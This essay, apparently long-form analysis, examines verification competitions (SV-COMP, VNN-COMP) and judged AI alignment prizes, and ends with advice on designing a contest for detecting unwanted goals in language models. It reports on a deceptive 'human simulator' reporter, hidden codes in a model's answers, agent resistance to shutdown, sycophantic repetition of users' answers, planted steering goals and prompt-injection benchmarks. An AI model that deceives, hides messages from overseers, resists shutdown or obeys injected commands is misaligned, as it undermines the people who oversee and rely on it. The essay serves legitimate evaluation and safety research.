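SV-COMP has compared software verification tools every year since 2012. The 2026 round had 36,402 tasks in C and 1,731 in Java (Beyer and Strejček, 2026, *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*). Each task consists of a program, a property and the expected answer, and a tool has 15 minutes of processor time to solve it. The properties for C include memory safety, the absence of arithmetic overflow, and termination (the program always stops). Anyone can contribute tasks to the public collection.

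Tools must usually support their answers with a *witness*. A witness for "violated" describes how to reach the error. A witness for "holds" typically contains facts that help rebuild the proof, such as a condition that stays true each time the program repeats a loop. Other programs, called validators, then try to confirm the witness. In 2026, the organisers cut the time for validating a "holds" witness from 15 minutes to five, to encourage witnesses that are much easier to check than the original task.

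Validating a witness is weaker than checking a SAT proof because validators are themselves complex verification tools and make mistakes. The validator that came first overall for "holds" witnesses confirmed 11 that it should have rejected. In several categories, including memory safety and programs with parallel threads, witnesses don't count towards the score for "holds" answers, and the organisers just compare the answer with the expected one.

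UAutomizer, from the University of Freiburg, won the overall ranking in 2026 for the fourth year in a row, as Ultimate's *Awards* records. These are the top three:

| Tool | Score | Tasks solved | Wrong "violated" | Wrong "holds" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAutomizer | 31,472 | 16,550 | 7 | 3 |
| CPAchecker | 27,979 | 21,632 | 4 | 0 |
| Symbiotic | 25,471 | 16,158 | 2 | 3 |

CPAchecker solved about 5,000 more tasks than the winner, UAutomizer, and made fewer mistakes. It lost because SV-COMP gives each category equal weight, however many tasks it contains, and UAutomizer was much better in small categories such as termination. If every task had counted equally, CPAchecker would have won by roughly 35,500 points to 28,000. Neither weighting is obviously right, but a user should look at the results for the category that resembles their own code.

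The leading tools are rarely wrong, but unreliable tools can finish in the top three despite the penalties. A new tool, iekke, took third place for programs with parallel threads even though it gave 44 wrong "violated" answers and 22 wrong "holds" answers. About one in 42 of its answers was wrong, well within what the break-even rule allows.

The best evidence about ordinary software comes from a category of 4,394 tasks based on real systems, including Linux device drivers, the coreutils command-line programs and a security module from Intel. The winner, Mopsa, solved 1,920 of them, or 44%, without a wrong answer. UAutomizer scored 730 of a possible 7,140 points in this category, or about 10%, compared with about half of the possible points overall. Competition tools can prove useful facts about real code, but the overall ranking is a poor guide to which tool will work on it. These tasks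 are easier to start on than most software, because somebody has already prepared the code and written the property to check.

A smaller test, a Huawei-sponsored prize for 66 selected tasks with parallel threads, gave a similar result. Deagle, which had won the full category of such programs, scored −11 out of 123, while Dartagnan, the runner-up in that category, scored 71. A few wrong answers can make the total negative on such a small set. Dartagnan's representative also works at Huawei, so the selection may have favored Dartagnan.

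A tool can score badly and still be useful. Infer, a bug finder that Meta uses on its own software, scored −131,447 in one category. No team supported its entry, and engineers use it to find likely bugs quickly rather than to prove that there are none.

### VNN-COMP and neural networks

A neural network is harder to verify than its size suggests, because each neuron with a ReLU cut-off is either on or off, and *n* neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations. The leading tools avoid trying them all by computing bounds. Take an invented network with one input *x* between −1 and 1 and the output

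*y* = 1.5 − ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*)

and suppose that *y* should always be positive. Each ReLU term lies between 0 and 1, so simple bounds show only that *y* is at least −0.5, which is not enough. The tool then splits the problem. If *x* is positive, the second term is zero, so *y* is at least 0.5. If *x* is negative, the first term is zero and *y* is again at least 0.5. That completes the proof. Real tools use tighter bounds and run many splits in parallel on graphics chips, but hard problems may still need too many splits.

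VNN-COMP has tested neural network verification tools since 2020. The 2026 round had 13 tools, with 3,373 instances in the regular track and 245 in an extended track (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Entrants and outsiders propose the groups of instances, and a group enters the regular track if at least half of the entrants vote for it.

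As in SAT solving, entrants have a good deal of influence over the test. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 22 groups of instances, and the team behind α,β-CROWN had proposed or helped to propose seven of them. α,β-CROWN won that year and again in 2026. Both reports have several authors who also enter tools, whereas the SAT Competition bars its organisers from competing. Automatic scoring and public result files limit the damage, but they don't make the choice of instances neutral.

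In 2025 α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 instances in the regular track, ahead of NeuralSAT with 2,437 and PyRAT with 2,092. In 2026 a new tool, vibecheck, came second. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had created it in two months with the AI coding program Claude Code. A deliberately basic tool that never splits a problem finished ahead of four others, so some instances are probably too easy to distinguish good tools.

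The size of a network says little about how hard the problem is:

| Group of instances | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Images of a vehicle ahead (cGAN) | 500,000–68 million | 5 |
| Image recognition (VGGNet16) | 138 million | up to 150,528 |

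The largest network has only 18 instances, some of which allow just one pixel to change. The vision transformers are the closest in design to language models, but their proposers had to make them shallow and narrow so that any tool might be able to verify them. They classify only about 60% of ordinary pictures correctly. Language models in use have billions of parameters or more, and nothing in the competition suggests that its tools could verify one. The tools are more relevant to small networks in machines. For example, the aerospace company Collins supplied networks of up to 262,000 parameters that predict when an aircraft part will wear out.

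### Wrong proofs that nobody noticed

The organizers of VNN-COMP, unlike those of SV-COMP, usually don't know the right answers. If tools disagree, the one that reports "violated" has to produce a valid counterexample. If no tool finds a counterexample, a tool that wrongly reports "holds" earns full points.

In 2023, no entrant found a counterexample for any of the vision transformer instances, and the tool Marabou reported all of them as proved. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

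Zhou and colleagues therefore built a test with known answers. They chose an input at random and trained a network to misclassify it but resist attacks everywhere else nearby. They kept only the 206 counterexamples, in 26 small networks, that strong automatic attacks failed to find. They also mixed in ordinary instances so that developers could not assume every property was false.

Three of the four tools tested reported proofs for instances that had counterexamples. On one network with nine hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each had one mode, out of two, that reported all nine instances as proved. The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly reported proofs for 19 of 20 vision transformer instances. PyRAT made no such errors, but it did not support the transformers.

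α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Both used a software library that handled one type of layer wrongly, by assuming that two of its settings were always equal. Agreement between tools is therefore weak evidence if they share code. The library's developers fixed the bug with the help of the new test cases. The result is more credible because some of the researchers also work on α,β-CROWN and had no interest in embarrassing it.

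VNN-COMP has since added a version of SoundnessBench. This version is easier to game than the original because its public description states that every instance has a counterexample. A developer could make a tool never answer "holds" on those instances without fixing its bugs. VNN-COMP has also added 100 networks that encode random SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, so the organisers know each answer in advance.

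The 2025 results also illustrate the break-even rule. SobolBox samples a network's inputs and reports "holds" if the extreme outputs it finds look safe, a method its author calls unsound. The organisers accepted 1,122 of its "holds" answers, more than they accepted from PyRAT, and counted 55 of SobolBox's results as incorrect or missing a counterexample. Before weighting, the accepted answers earned 11,220 points and the 55 errors lost 8,250, so answering without a proof gained more points than it lost, although SobolBox still came last.

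The number of errors depended heavily on how the organisers judged counterexamples. Computers round numbers slightly differently, so an input can violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. When the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth, SobolBox's errors rose from 55 to 437 and NeuralSAT's from 5 to 17. In 2026 the organisers stopped counting borderline counterexamples against tools that had answered "holds".

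Kaulen and colleagues name compulsory proofs for "holds" results as a longer-term goal. AI-written tools make this more urgent, because the researchers who submit them may know less about the code than if they had written it themselves, and a checked proof lets others trust a result regardless of who wrote the tool.

### Tuning to known problems

A certificate can confirm a tool's answer without showing whether the tool would do well on a new problem. Heule and colleagues report that developers tune their SAT solvers to old formulas, so the organisers of the 2018 SAT competition used only new ones. The organisers could have shuffled the old formulas instead, but the order of clauses sometimes contains information that a solver can legitimately use.

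SV-COMP is more exposed to tuning. Its tasks are public, and teams can repeatedly submit new versions of their tools and see the results before the final evaluation. In 2026 these trial runs used 53 years of processor time for verification, compared with nine years for the final. The trial runs help developers find bugs, but the final uses almost the same tasks, so its scores probably overstate how well the tools do on other programs.

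CASC, a yearly contest for programs that prove theorems in formal logic, has rules against tuning. Entrants may not store information about individual problems from its public library or choose strategies for particular ones. Any machine learning they use has to generalise beyond the problems it learned from. The organisers favour problems they have not yet released and rearrange the formulas so that a program can't recognise a problem by its layout. They also test each program on false theorems to see whether it "proves" any. The rule about generalising is hard to enforce, but using unreleased problems reduces the benefit of breaking it.

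### Planted bugs, real bugs and patches

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, held from 2023 to 2025, was closer to everyday security work. Teams built AI systems to find and repair bugs in widely used open-source software without human help. The organisers planted bugs in the code. To get credit for finding a bug, a system generally had to supply an input that triggered it, which is the same kind of evidence as a counterexample in verification.

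In the final, by DARPA's count, the systems found 54 planted bugs and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real bugs and supplied patches for 11. Finding real bugs is good evidence that the skill carries over to ordinary software, but nobody knows how many others the code contained, so we can't calculate what share of them the systems found. The systems patched 80% of the planted bugs they found and 61% of the real ones, but with so few cases, the difference could be due to chance.

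The organisers tested each patch by rebuilding the program, running the input that had triggered the bug, and checking that the program still passed its normal tests. A patch can pass these checks even if a similar input still triggers the bug, or if the patch breaks a function that the tests don't cover. A verification tool could in principle rule out a whole class of errors, such as writing outside a block of memory, but judging by SV-COMP's results, it would often run out of time on real code.

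### The statement and what it leaves out

Even a perfect proof establishes only the statement as written, which may differ from the problem it was meant to express. This issue has become prominent in Lean, a language in which people and AI systems write mathematics and programs together with proofs that a small trusted program checks. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh compared the Lean version of a standard set of contest problems with the original wording and found that more than half of the problems did not match. A system could therefore produce a flawless proof of a different or easier problem.

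Verified programming has the same weakness. Verina, a 2025 benchmark of programming tasks in Lean, separately scores the program, the formal statement of what it should do, and the proof. This is useful because a program that always returns an empty list provably satisfies the statement "the output is in order" but doesn't sort its input.

For safety properties, the gap can be much larger. VNN-COMP's safeNLP instances concern small networks that could help a chatbot recognise medical questions or questions about whether it is human. Another model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The proposers generate rewordings of a sentence and draw the smallest box that contains all their number lists. The tool must then prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. Many of these points correspond to no real sentence, and the proof does not cover rewordings that fall outside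 the box or mistakes by the model that produced the numbers. A proof checker cannot determine whether the box contains the ways people actually ask these questions.

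## Judged prizes for alignment questions that have no score

For many alignment questions, researchers have neither the exact statement a proof checker needs nor the score a leaderboard needs. Organisers can still hold a contest on such questions, such as how to build an AI system that accepts being switched off, if judges read the entries and decide which ones deserve money. However, the judges have to read every entry, and the result depends on their taste. Two winning entries may also have so little in common that nobody can say which is better.

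The AI Alignment Prize, an early example, drew more than 40 entries in its first round in late 2017, and the organisers raised the prize money from a planned $5,000 to $15,000, as Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano report in *From Announcement*. Interest then fell. In a discussion of the fourth round's results under the post *Announcement*, a reader who had felt discouraged in round two suggested that newcomers gave up because the winning entries looked polished. Another reader looked through 16 awards and could not find a winner with a full-time occupation outside alignment. The prize money seems to have gone mostly to people already in the field.

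### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano, one of those organisers, later founded the Alignment Research Center, which offered a prize in 2022 for ways to get a model to report what it knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary building to explain the problem. The building protects a diamond, and an AI system controls its defences. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the building's camera will show if a given plan is carried out. The system carries out plans whose predicted videos look good to human judges.

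Suppose that under one plan, a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake. The video still appears to show the diamond, so people approve the plan. But to predict the video, the predictor had to work out what would happen in the room, so its internal state should contain information about the swap. Christiano and colleagues want to train another part, the reporter, to read that state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

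The obvious way to train it is on simple cases, where people are sure of the right answer. Two very different reporters would do perfectly on these:

- The *direct translator* puts what the predictor has worked out about the room into words.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that answer.

They disagree only when the video would fool people, and people can't label those cases correctly for training. If people also mislabel some of the simple cases, training will favour the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

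### Prizes for surviving the known objections

Christiano and colleagues test ideas in a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a possible world in which the method would produce a dishonest reporter. One such counterexample is enough to reject the method, even if that world is unlikely. They use this rule because they worry that a method which works on today's models could suddenly fail on much more capable ones, and because it lets them test ideas quickly without running experiments. A critic replied that training data alone never determine which reporter you get, so a solution probably has to exploit something specific about real models, and this rule excludes such solutions.

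The game gave the judges a fairly clear standard. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) offered at least $5,000 for a proposal that survived every counterexample already published. A proposal that was new to the organisers could earn $50,000 if it was promising enough or if breaking it required a new idea.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals. The center awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000, but no $50,000 prizes.

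Sam Marks won a prize for proposing that training penalise reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's state has barely changed. Imagine a robber who puts a screen showing a fake video in front of the camera, first in one second, then in half a second, and so on until the screen goes up between two frames. The direct translator gives almost the same answers about the last two attempts, but the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". The counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes such a state but reverses its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would jump too.

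The largest group of winners proposed rewarding a reporter when its answers helped a second AI, for instance to reconstruct the predictor's internal state. An honest description of the room would help, but so would a code hidden in the choice of words. Entrants tried to block such codes by limiting the possible answers and requiring them to be consistent. The organisers then had to find a harder counterexample, in which the reporter hides its code in claims that nothing on camera can contradict, such as claims about the far side of the Moon.

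The organisers found counterexamples to every family of proposals. Some entries contained tricks or counterexamples new to the organisers, but most explored approaches they had already considered. The proposals were also more similar than they had expected.

The organisers also admit to "many fuzzy judgment calls" and slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and say they had no time to correct mistakes. Only 30 proposals had arrived by 14 January, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, so most came in the final month. One entrant later argued that the published counterexample did not apply to their proposal. Well into the discussion, an organiser realised they had been looking at a different proposal by the same entrant. The organiser then sketched a new counterexample but did not fully work it out.

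Credit was also hard to assign. In the comments on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, David Dalrymple, who had received $5,000 for an earlier idea, estimated that he would have been half as likely to have the idea without a comment by Scott Viteri. By that estimate, Dalrymple's contribution alone was worth half the idea, Viteri's alone was worth nothing, and the two together were worth all of it. The Shapley value, a standard way to divide such gains, averages what each person adds when he contributes first and when he contributes second. Viteri adds nothing if he is first and half if he is second, so Dalrymple suggested giving him a quarter of the money.

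Holden Karnofsky, one of the winners, writes in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that the contest existed mostly to find people the Alignment Research Center might hire, so the proposals may not have been the main aim. The contest did fairly well at finding people. Jacob Hilton, another winner, joined the organisation and now works on the estimation methods behind the White-Box Challenge. Marks later ran one of the 2025 auditing games with others. But Hilton and several other winners already worked in AI safety, so their later work can't be credited entirely to the prize.

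The problem is still open. Aletheia's Quest scored detectors only on lies that someone could already label, so it did not test cases like the vault example, which nobody can label.

### Larger models that do worse

The Inverse Scaling Prize, which ran from June to October 2022, was for evidence instead of proposals. Language models usually improve at a task as developers give them more parameters, data and computing power. Entrants had to find important tasks on which models get worse, since these might show that training teaches them something undesirable.

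*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a prize that combined measurement with judgement. Each entry needed at least 300 examples, results for OpenAI's GPT-3 models and an argument that the task mattered. The organisers also tested entries on unreleased models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so a task could not win by exploiting a quirk of GPT-3. Crowdworkers checked the answers for the winning tasks. This matters because a set of true-or-false questions with the answers swapped would almost certainly show inverse scaling.

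The contest received 99 submissions, and eleven won third prizes of $5,000. The organisers awarded none of the five second prizes of $20,000 on offer, nor the grand prize of $100,000. In *Inverse Scaling Prize*, their announcement of the winners, they suspect that robust inverse scaling is rare, and say that many of the tasks that showed it felt niche. No entry made a compelling case that the failure would cause serious harm in real use.

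Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, then ran the winning tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had used about five times as much computing power in training as any model in the contest. These are the tasks and the trends they found:

| Task | What the model has to do | Trend as PaLM gets larger |
|---|---|---|
| Redefine | Give the first digit of π after reading that π is now 462 | Worse |
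| Prompt Injection | Copy and capitalise a command without obeying it | Worse |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern at the end | Worse |
| Into the Unknown | Choose the fact that adds new information | Worse |
| Memo Trap | End a famous quotation with a different word | Worse, then better |
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence without fixing its mistake | Worse, then better |
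| Modus Tollens | Conclude that John has no pet, given that any pet would mean a dog and he has no dog | Worse, then better |
| NeQA | Answer a question that contains "not" | Worse, then better |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | Worse, then better |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | Worse, then better |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after examples that mostly share one answer | Better |

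Wei and colleagues suggest that such tasks contain an easier task that some models do instead. In one NeQA question, the model has to pick what a beagle is not a type of, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the choices. A small model answers at random and is right half the time. A medium-sized one can identify beagles as dogs but doesn't account for the "not", so it does worse than chance. A large enough model accounts for the "not" and answers correctly.

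Reversal didn't mean the models had mastered the tasks. On Memo Trap, Resisting Correction and NeQA, the largest PaLM model still did worse than the smallest. OpenAI's GPT-4 later got every Hindsight Neglect question right but did poorly on Memo Trap. When Wei and colleagues put one solved example before each question, performance no longer fell steadily with size on any of the four tasks at the top of the table.

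The contest's most lasting result is probably that trends seen in small models can reverse in larger ones, which neither the organisers nor the entrants had set out to show. Some reversals are for the worse, as on Prompt Injection, where the contest's own models first improved with scale and then declined. A developer who had tested only small models would have been wrongly reassured.

Readers found faults that the judges had missed. One noticed that the right answer in Modus Tollens always seemed to be "yes", so a model could get full marks without using any logic. McKenzie and colleagues later acknowledged that this imbalance might explain why accuracy on the task rose and fell during training. Another reader suggested keeping half of the tasks secret to test future models. The organisers published the data for all the winners, so developers could train models on it.

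### Essays on two open problems

The AI Alignment Awards relied even more on judgement. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* offered up to $100,000 for progress on either of two problems. One was goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The other was the shutdown problem, which is how to design a useful agent that neither resists nor seeks shutdown.

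*Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (2023) reports 118 submissions and seven final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000. The judges published their comments, which are more informative than a ranking. Thane Ruthenis, who had also won a latent knowledge prize, received $11,000 for an essay on how training leads a system to the wrong goal. The prize rewarded Ruthenis's understanding of the problem, which the judge John Wentworth praised, though he wrote that the proposal itself "isn't particularly promising".

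Other entries contained results that anyone can check. Maximilian Snyder proved that two reasonable-looking rules for an agent conflict:

1. If two actions make shutdown equally likely, prefer the one with the higher expected utility.
2. If one action is better than another both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't, prefer it, whatever the chances of shutdown.

The second rule is meant to stop the agent from paying to influence whether it is shut down. Here is an invented case in which the rules clash:

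| Action | Chance of shutdown | Utility if shut down | Utility if not | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |

The first rule requires the agent to prefer A to B and C to D, and the second requires it to prefer B to C and D to A. These preferences are circular, so any proposed solution to the shutdown problem has to give up at least one of the rules. Nate Soares, another judge, expected the result to be useful for analysing such proposals.

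Elliott Thornley won the largest prize, $16,000, for theorems about the shutdown problem and a possible solution. He proposes training agents to have a *preferential gap* between any two futures in which shutdown happens at different times, so that they have no reason to give anything up to change the time. Someone with a preferential gap between tea and coffee still has no preference when the coffee comes with a penny, whereas someone indifferent between them would then take the coffee. Thornley has since published the theorems in a philosophy journal and, with colleagues, tried the training method on simple simulated agents.

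A team that included Ethan Perez won with a method that uses language models to write tests for other models. The team used it to produce 154 data sets and found new cases of inverse scaling, including that larger models more often repeat back a user's preferred answer. Perez had also helped to organise the Inverse Scaling Prize, and his team's work arguably came closer to that contest's goal than its 99 submissions did. Because Perez advised the Awards, only his three teammates received money.

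The choice of judges drew criticism from the start. One machine-learning researcher said the four main judges had only one first-author paper at a top conference between them, and warned that outsiders would conclude the field had plenty of money but no senior researchers willing to take part. An organiser of the Inverse Scaling Prize agreed that large sums, subjective criteria and an insular panel would look suspicious, even if the judging was fair. The contest's own organisers replied that they had not designed it for established researchers, and that nobody had yet defined these problems well enough for precise criteria.

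None of the three contests paid its largest advertised prize:

| Contest | Entries | Prize money awarded | Largest prize offered | Largest prize awarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent knowledge | 197 | $274,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| Inverse Scaling | 99 | $55,000 | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| AI Alignment Awards | 118 | $61,000, plus honourable mentions | Up to $100,000 | $16,000 |

This suggests that the judges did not lower their standards to award a top prize. It also made the contests cheap to fund. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, gave $49,500 for the Inverse Scaling Prize and $75,000 for the AI Alignment Awards.

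### Paying for new benchmarks

SafeBench, which the Center for AI Safety opened in March 2024, offered $250,000 for new safety benchmarks. Judges chose the winners, but the entries were tests that other researchers could use to score AI systems. The top winners included Cybench, which tests AI agents on hacking exercises, and AgentDojo, which tests whether an agent obeys malicious commands hidden in the material it reads. AgentDojo measures much the same weakness as the Inverse Scaling Prize's Prompt Injection task, but in a realistic setting.

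The US government's AI Safety Institute used Cybench to test a Claude model in November 2024 and AgentDojo to study agent hijacking in January 2025. SafeBench announced its winners only in the spring of 2025, so the awards did not cause this early adoption. The prospect of a prize may have encouraged some teams, but a prize for finished benchmarks probably rewards some work that would have appeared anyway.

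### Reading hundreds of entries

In 2025 OpenAI ran a judged contest on Kaggle to find ways to make a model misbehave. It drew more than 600 submissions, according to Durner, an entrant, and jurors from leading AI companies volunteered their time. If two jurors had spent an hour each on every submission, the judging would have taken more than 1,200 hours, or 30 weeks of full-time work for one person.

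AI tools make entries much easier to produce. The Inverse Scaling organisers expected that participants in future contests could generate large data sets within minutes. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* warns that AI-generated research could make evaluation, rather than production, the limit on the growth of knowledge. The warning is about science in general, but judged prizes are especially exposed to this problem because they pay people to submit.

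The earlier contests had ways to save judges' time, though they date from before AI-written entries were common. The AI Alignment Awards asked for short essays and had about ten students read them first. This saves experts' time, but a student may reject an unusual idea without recognising that it's good. The Alignment Research Center didn't promise separate prizes for several proposals by one person, so people had less to gain from submitting many. It could also publish a counterexample to a common idea, which all later proposals had to address. This works well against many variations on one idea, but a judge still has to find the flaw in an AI-written proposal when it is buried in pages of plausible argument.

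## Designing a competition for alignment or verification

Suppose a foundation wants better tools for finding unwanted goals in language models and is considering a contest. An unwanted goal is a result that developers never intended but that the model works towards in many situations. For example, an assistant might steer people towards one airline when they book flights, and also when they ask for help with a budget or a school essay. The foundation has to decide what the tools are for, what would show that they work outside the contest, who makes the test models, what stays hidden, how to score, how many attempts to allow, when to publish code and when to stop. The order matters because each decision limits the later ones.

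### The real use and the evidence of transfer

In practice, auditors would use these methods before a model is released. A developer finishes training a model and gives an auditor its weights for a week. The auditor has no list of suspected goals, no clean copy of the model and no labelled examples of similar models. Contestants should not get these either, because labelled examples probably contributed a good deal to the near-perfect scores in the 2022 trojan contest.

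Before the contest opens, the organisers write down what would convince them that the winning tools work elsewhere. They could freeze the five best tools and wait for developers to discover unwanted goals in their own models by other means. The results have transferred if the winning tool finds more of those goals than an auditor who only chats with the model. This check is necessary because the SAT solver that did best on the main track did worst inside other programs.

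Waiting makes this a blind test. ForecastBench, which ranks AI systems by how well they predict events, also depends on waiting. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, a model joins the ranking 50 days after its first forecast, when enough questions have resolved. Natural goals will accumulate much more slowly than resolved questions. If a tool finds seven of ten natural goals, the standard error of its success rate is about 14 percentage points, so the check can expose a complete failure to transfer but can't rank good tools.

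### Forty models that count as thirteen

Several outside teams should make the test models, each with its own method, because success in AuditBench depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target model. For every model with an unwanted goal, its team should also train a second model by the same method, but with a harmless habit instead. Then a tool can't score well just by detecting that a model has had extra training.

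Suppose eight teams each make five models with planted goals. The five models from each team share a recipe, so a tool that succeeds on one will probably succeed on the others, and the forty models provide less evidence than forty made independently. If a tool finds 70% of the goals overall, and the correlation between its results on two models from the same team is 0.5, its chance of succeeding on another model from that team is 85% after a success and 35% after a failure.

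To see how much this matters, count each success as 1 and each failure as 0. One result has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The variance of the total is the sum of the 40 separate variances, plus a covariance of 0.5 × 0.21 for each model paired with each of its four relatives:

variance of total = 40 × 0.21 × (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 40 × 0.21 × 3

Dividing by 40² gives the variance of the success rate, 0.21 × 3 ÷ 40, which is the same as 0.21 ÷ 13.3. The 40 models therefore carry as much information as about 13 independent ones. For *k* families of *m* models with correlation ρ, the general formula is

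effective sample = *km* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

The standard error is √(0.21 ÷ 13.3), or about 12.5 percentage points, so the true success rate could easily be anywhere from 45% to 95%. Other arrangements give these results:

| Families | Models in each | Total models | Effective sample | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 40 | 13.3 | 12.5 points |
| 8 | 50 | 400 | 15.7 | 11.6 points |
| 20 | 2 | 40 | 26.7 | 8.9 points |
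| 24 | 5 | 120 | 40 | 7.2 points |
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 40 | 7.2 points |

Collecting ten times as many models from the same eight teams would hardly help, because the effective sample size can never exceed *k* ÷ ρ, which is 16 here. Spreading the original 40 models over 20 teams would help much more. The 12 extra teams would cost up to $300,000 at the $25,000 that Aletheia's Quest offered each dataset team.

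The correlation of 0.5 is a guess. If it were 0.2, the 40 models would count as 22 independent ones, and if it were 0.8, they would count as fewer than ten. The organisers can estimate the correlation from a pilot. They can also compare two tools more precisely than they can measure either one, because both tools are tested on the same models and an unusually hard family lowers both scores.

### What to hide and what to reward

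The organisers should hide whole families of models, including the recipes used to make them. If entrants could practise on one of a team's models and were then tested on another, their tools might learn to recognise that team's work. Entrants can practise on older models with planted flaws.

A current contest applies the same principle to benchmarks instead of families. AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026* describes a contest run by a Stanford laboratory, in which a program predicts, without running an AI system, whether that system will answer a question correctly. Before preparing the data, the organisers randomly assign whole benchmarks to a public training pool or a private test pool, and they don't release the recorded responses in the test pool. Entrants submit code, which runs on the organisers' platform without web access. The foundation should run its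 entries the same way, so that the test models never leave its computers.

Each tool examines a model and either names one goal or reports that it found nothing. AuditBench, by comparison, allows ten guesses. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses a quarter of a point, and "nothing found" earns zero. By the break-even rule for verification contests, a tool gains on average from naming a goal if it is more than 20% sure. That threshold suits an audit because a false alarm wastes a few days, while a model with a missed goal may be released to the public.

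Judges compare each report with the planted goal without knowing which tool wrote the report. If a tool names a goal that nobody planted, the organisers use new prompts to test whether it is real, and give full credit if it is. The 2023 trojan contest did not do this. Every family has equal weight.

The Stanford contest also rewards programs that need little evidence. Each program predicts a system's results on a benchmark six times, after seeing 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 of its recorded answers there. If *Bₙ* is the Brier score of its forecasts after *n* answers (lower is better), then

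score = 0.1*B*₀ + 0.2(*B*₁ + *B*₃ + *B*₇ + *B*₁₅) + 0.1*B*₃₁

In AIMS's illustration, a program's Brier score falls from 0.22 with no answers to 0.09 with 31, and its overall score is 0.14. A low overall score requires good predictions from very few answers. An auditing contest could similarly score each tool after one, two, four and eight hours of computing time.

### Attempts, code and an end date

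Most contests of this kind have a public leaderboard. Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, used data from 57 Kaggle contests to estimate the effect of leaderboards. In their model, displaying a leaderboard raised the number of submissions by 21% and the best score by 1.7%. They also ran 44 student contests, randomly assigning a leaderboard to half of them, and again found that leaderboards helped.

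These gains are modest, and they depend on a leaderboard whose scores reflect real differences between teams. In the Kaggle contests, the correlation between the live and final scores was 0.99. If the foundation set aside four of its 20 families for a leaderboard, the standard error of each score would be about 20 points, and teams would be responding to noise. The foundation would do better to have no leaderboard and use all 20 families in the final. Each team can make a few trial runs, which show only whether its program works, and must then enter one version. If a team could instead enter ten equally good versions with independent errors, the best-of-many calculation implies that its highest score would be about 14 points too high.

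The Stanford contest can give more feedback because it has plenty of data. It draws a new sample of up to 1,000 system–question pairs for each submission, then compares the final entries on a common sample. This makes it hard to tune a program to particular questions. However, the feedback identifies each hidden benchmark by a permanent code, so a team that submits often can still learn which benchmarks its method handles badly. The rules forbid using the codes to identify the benchmarks, but a team could adjust its method without knowing what they are.

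Teams should keep their code private until the round ends, because nobody yet knows the best way to find an unwanted goal. In Boudreau and Lakhani's biology experiment, immediate sharing led to 70% fewer submissions and 30% fewer approaches. After the round, anyone who accepts a prize should publish their code and a report measuring what each component contributes, because open code let SAT teams build on earlier winners. AIMS requires code and a technical report from anyone who wants to present, and plans to rerun the methods. NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that hosts AIMS, tells its reviewers that a strong competition should produce "scientific insight and lasting community resources, not just a leaderboard".

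The foundation should announce at the start that it will retire the test after two rounds, or earlier if plain chat with the model finds 90% of the goals. A test that easy would be as little use as the Iris set in Aletheia's Quest. The organisers should then publish most of the test models but keep a few families sealed, so that they can later compare old and new tools on them.

### What changes for verification

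A contest for verification tools needs fewer safeguards against wrong answers, because the organisers can pay only for proofs that an independent checker accepts. They don't need judges or a penalty for guessing. They still need new problems in each round to discourage entrants from tuning their tools to earlier ones.

The choice of problems is harder to protect if entrants can propose them, as in VNN-COMP. Engineers who need the proofs should write the properties instead. The organisers should also count sources as described above, because a thousand properties of one aircraft controller are closer to one test than to a thousand.

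### How much to pay and whom to admit

There is little evidence on the effects of prizes. Challenge Works (2026), an organisation that runs prizes, explains that they are difficult to compare because they differ so much.

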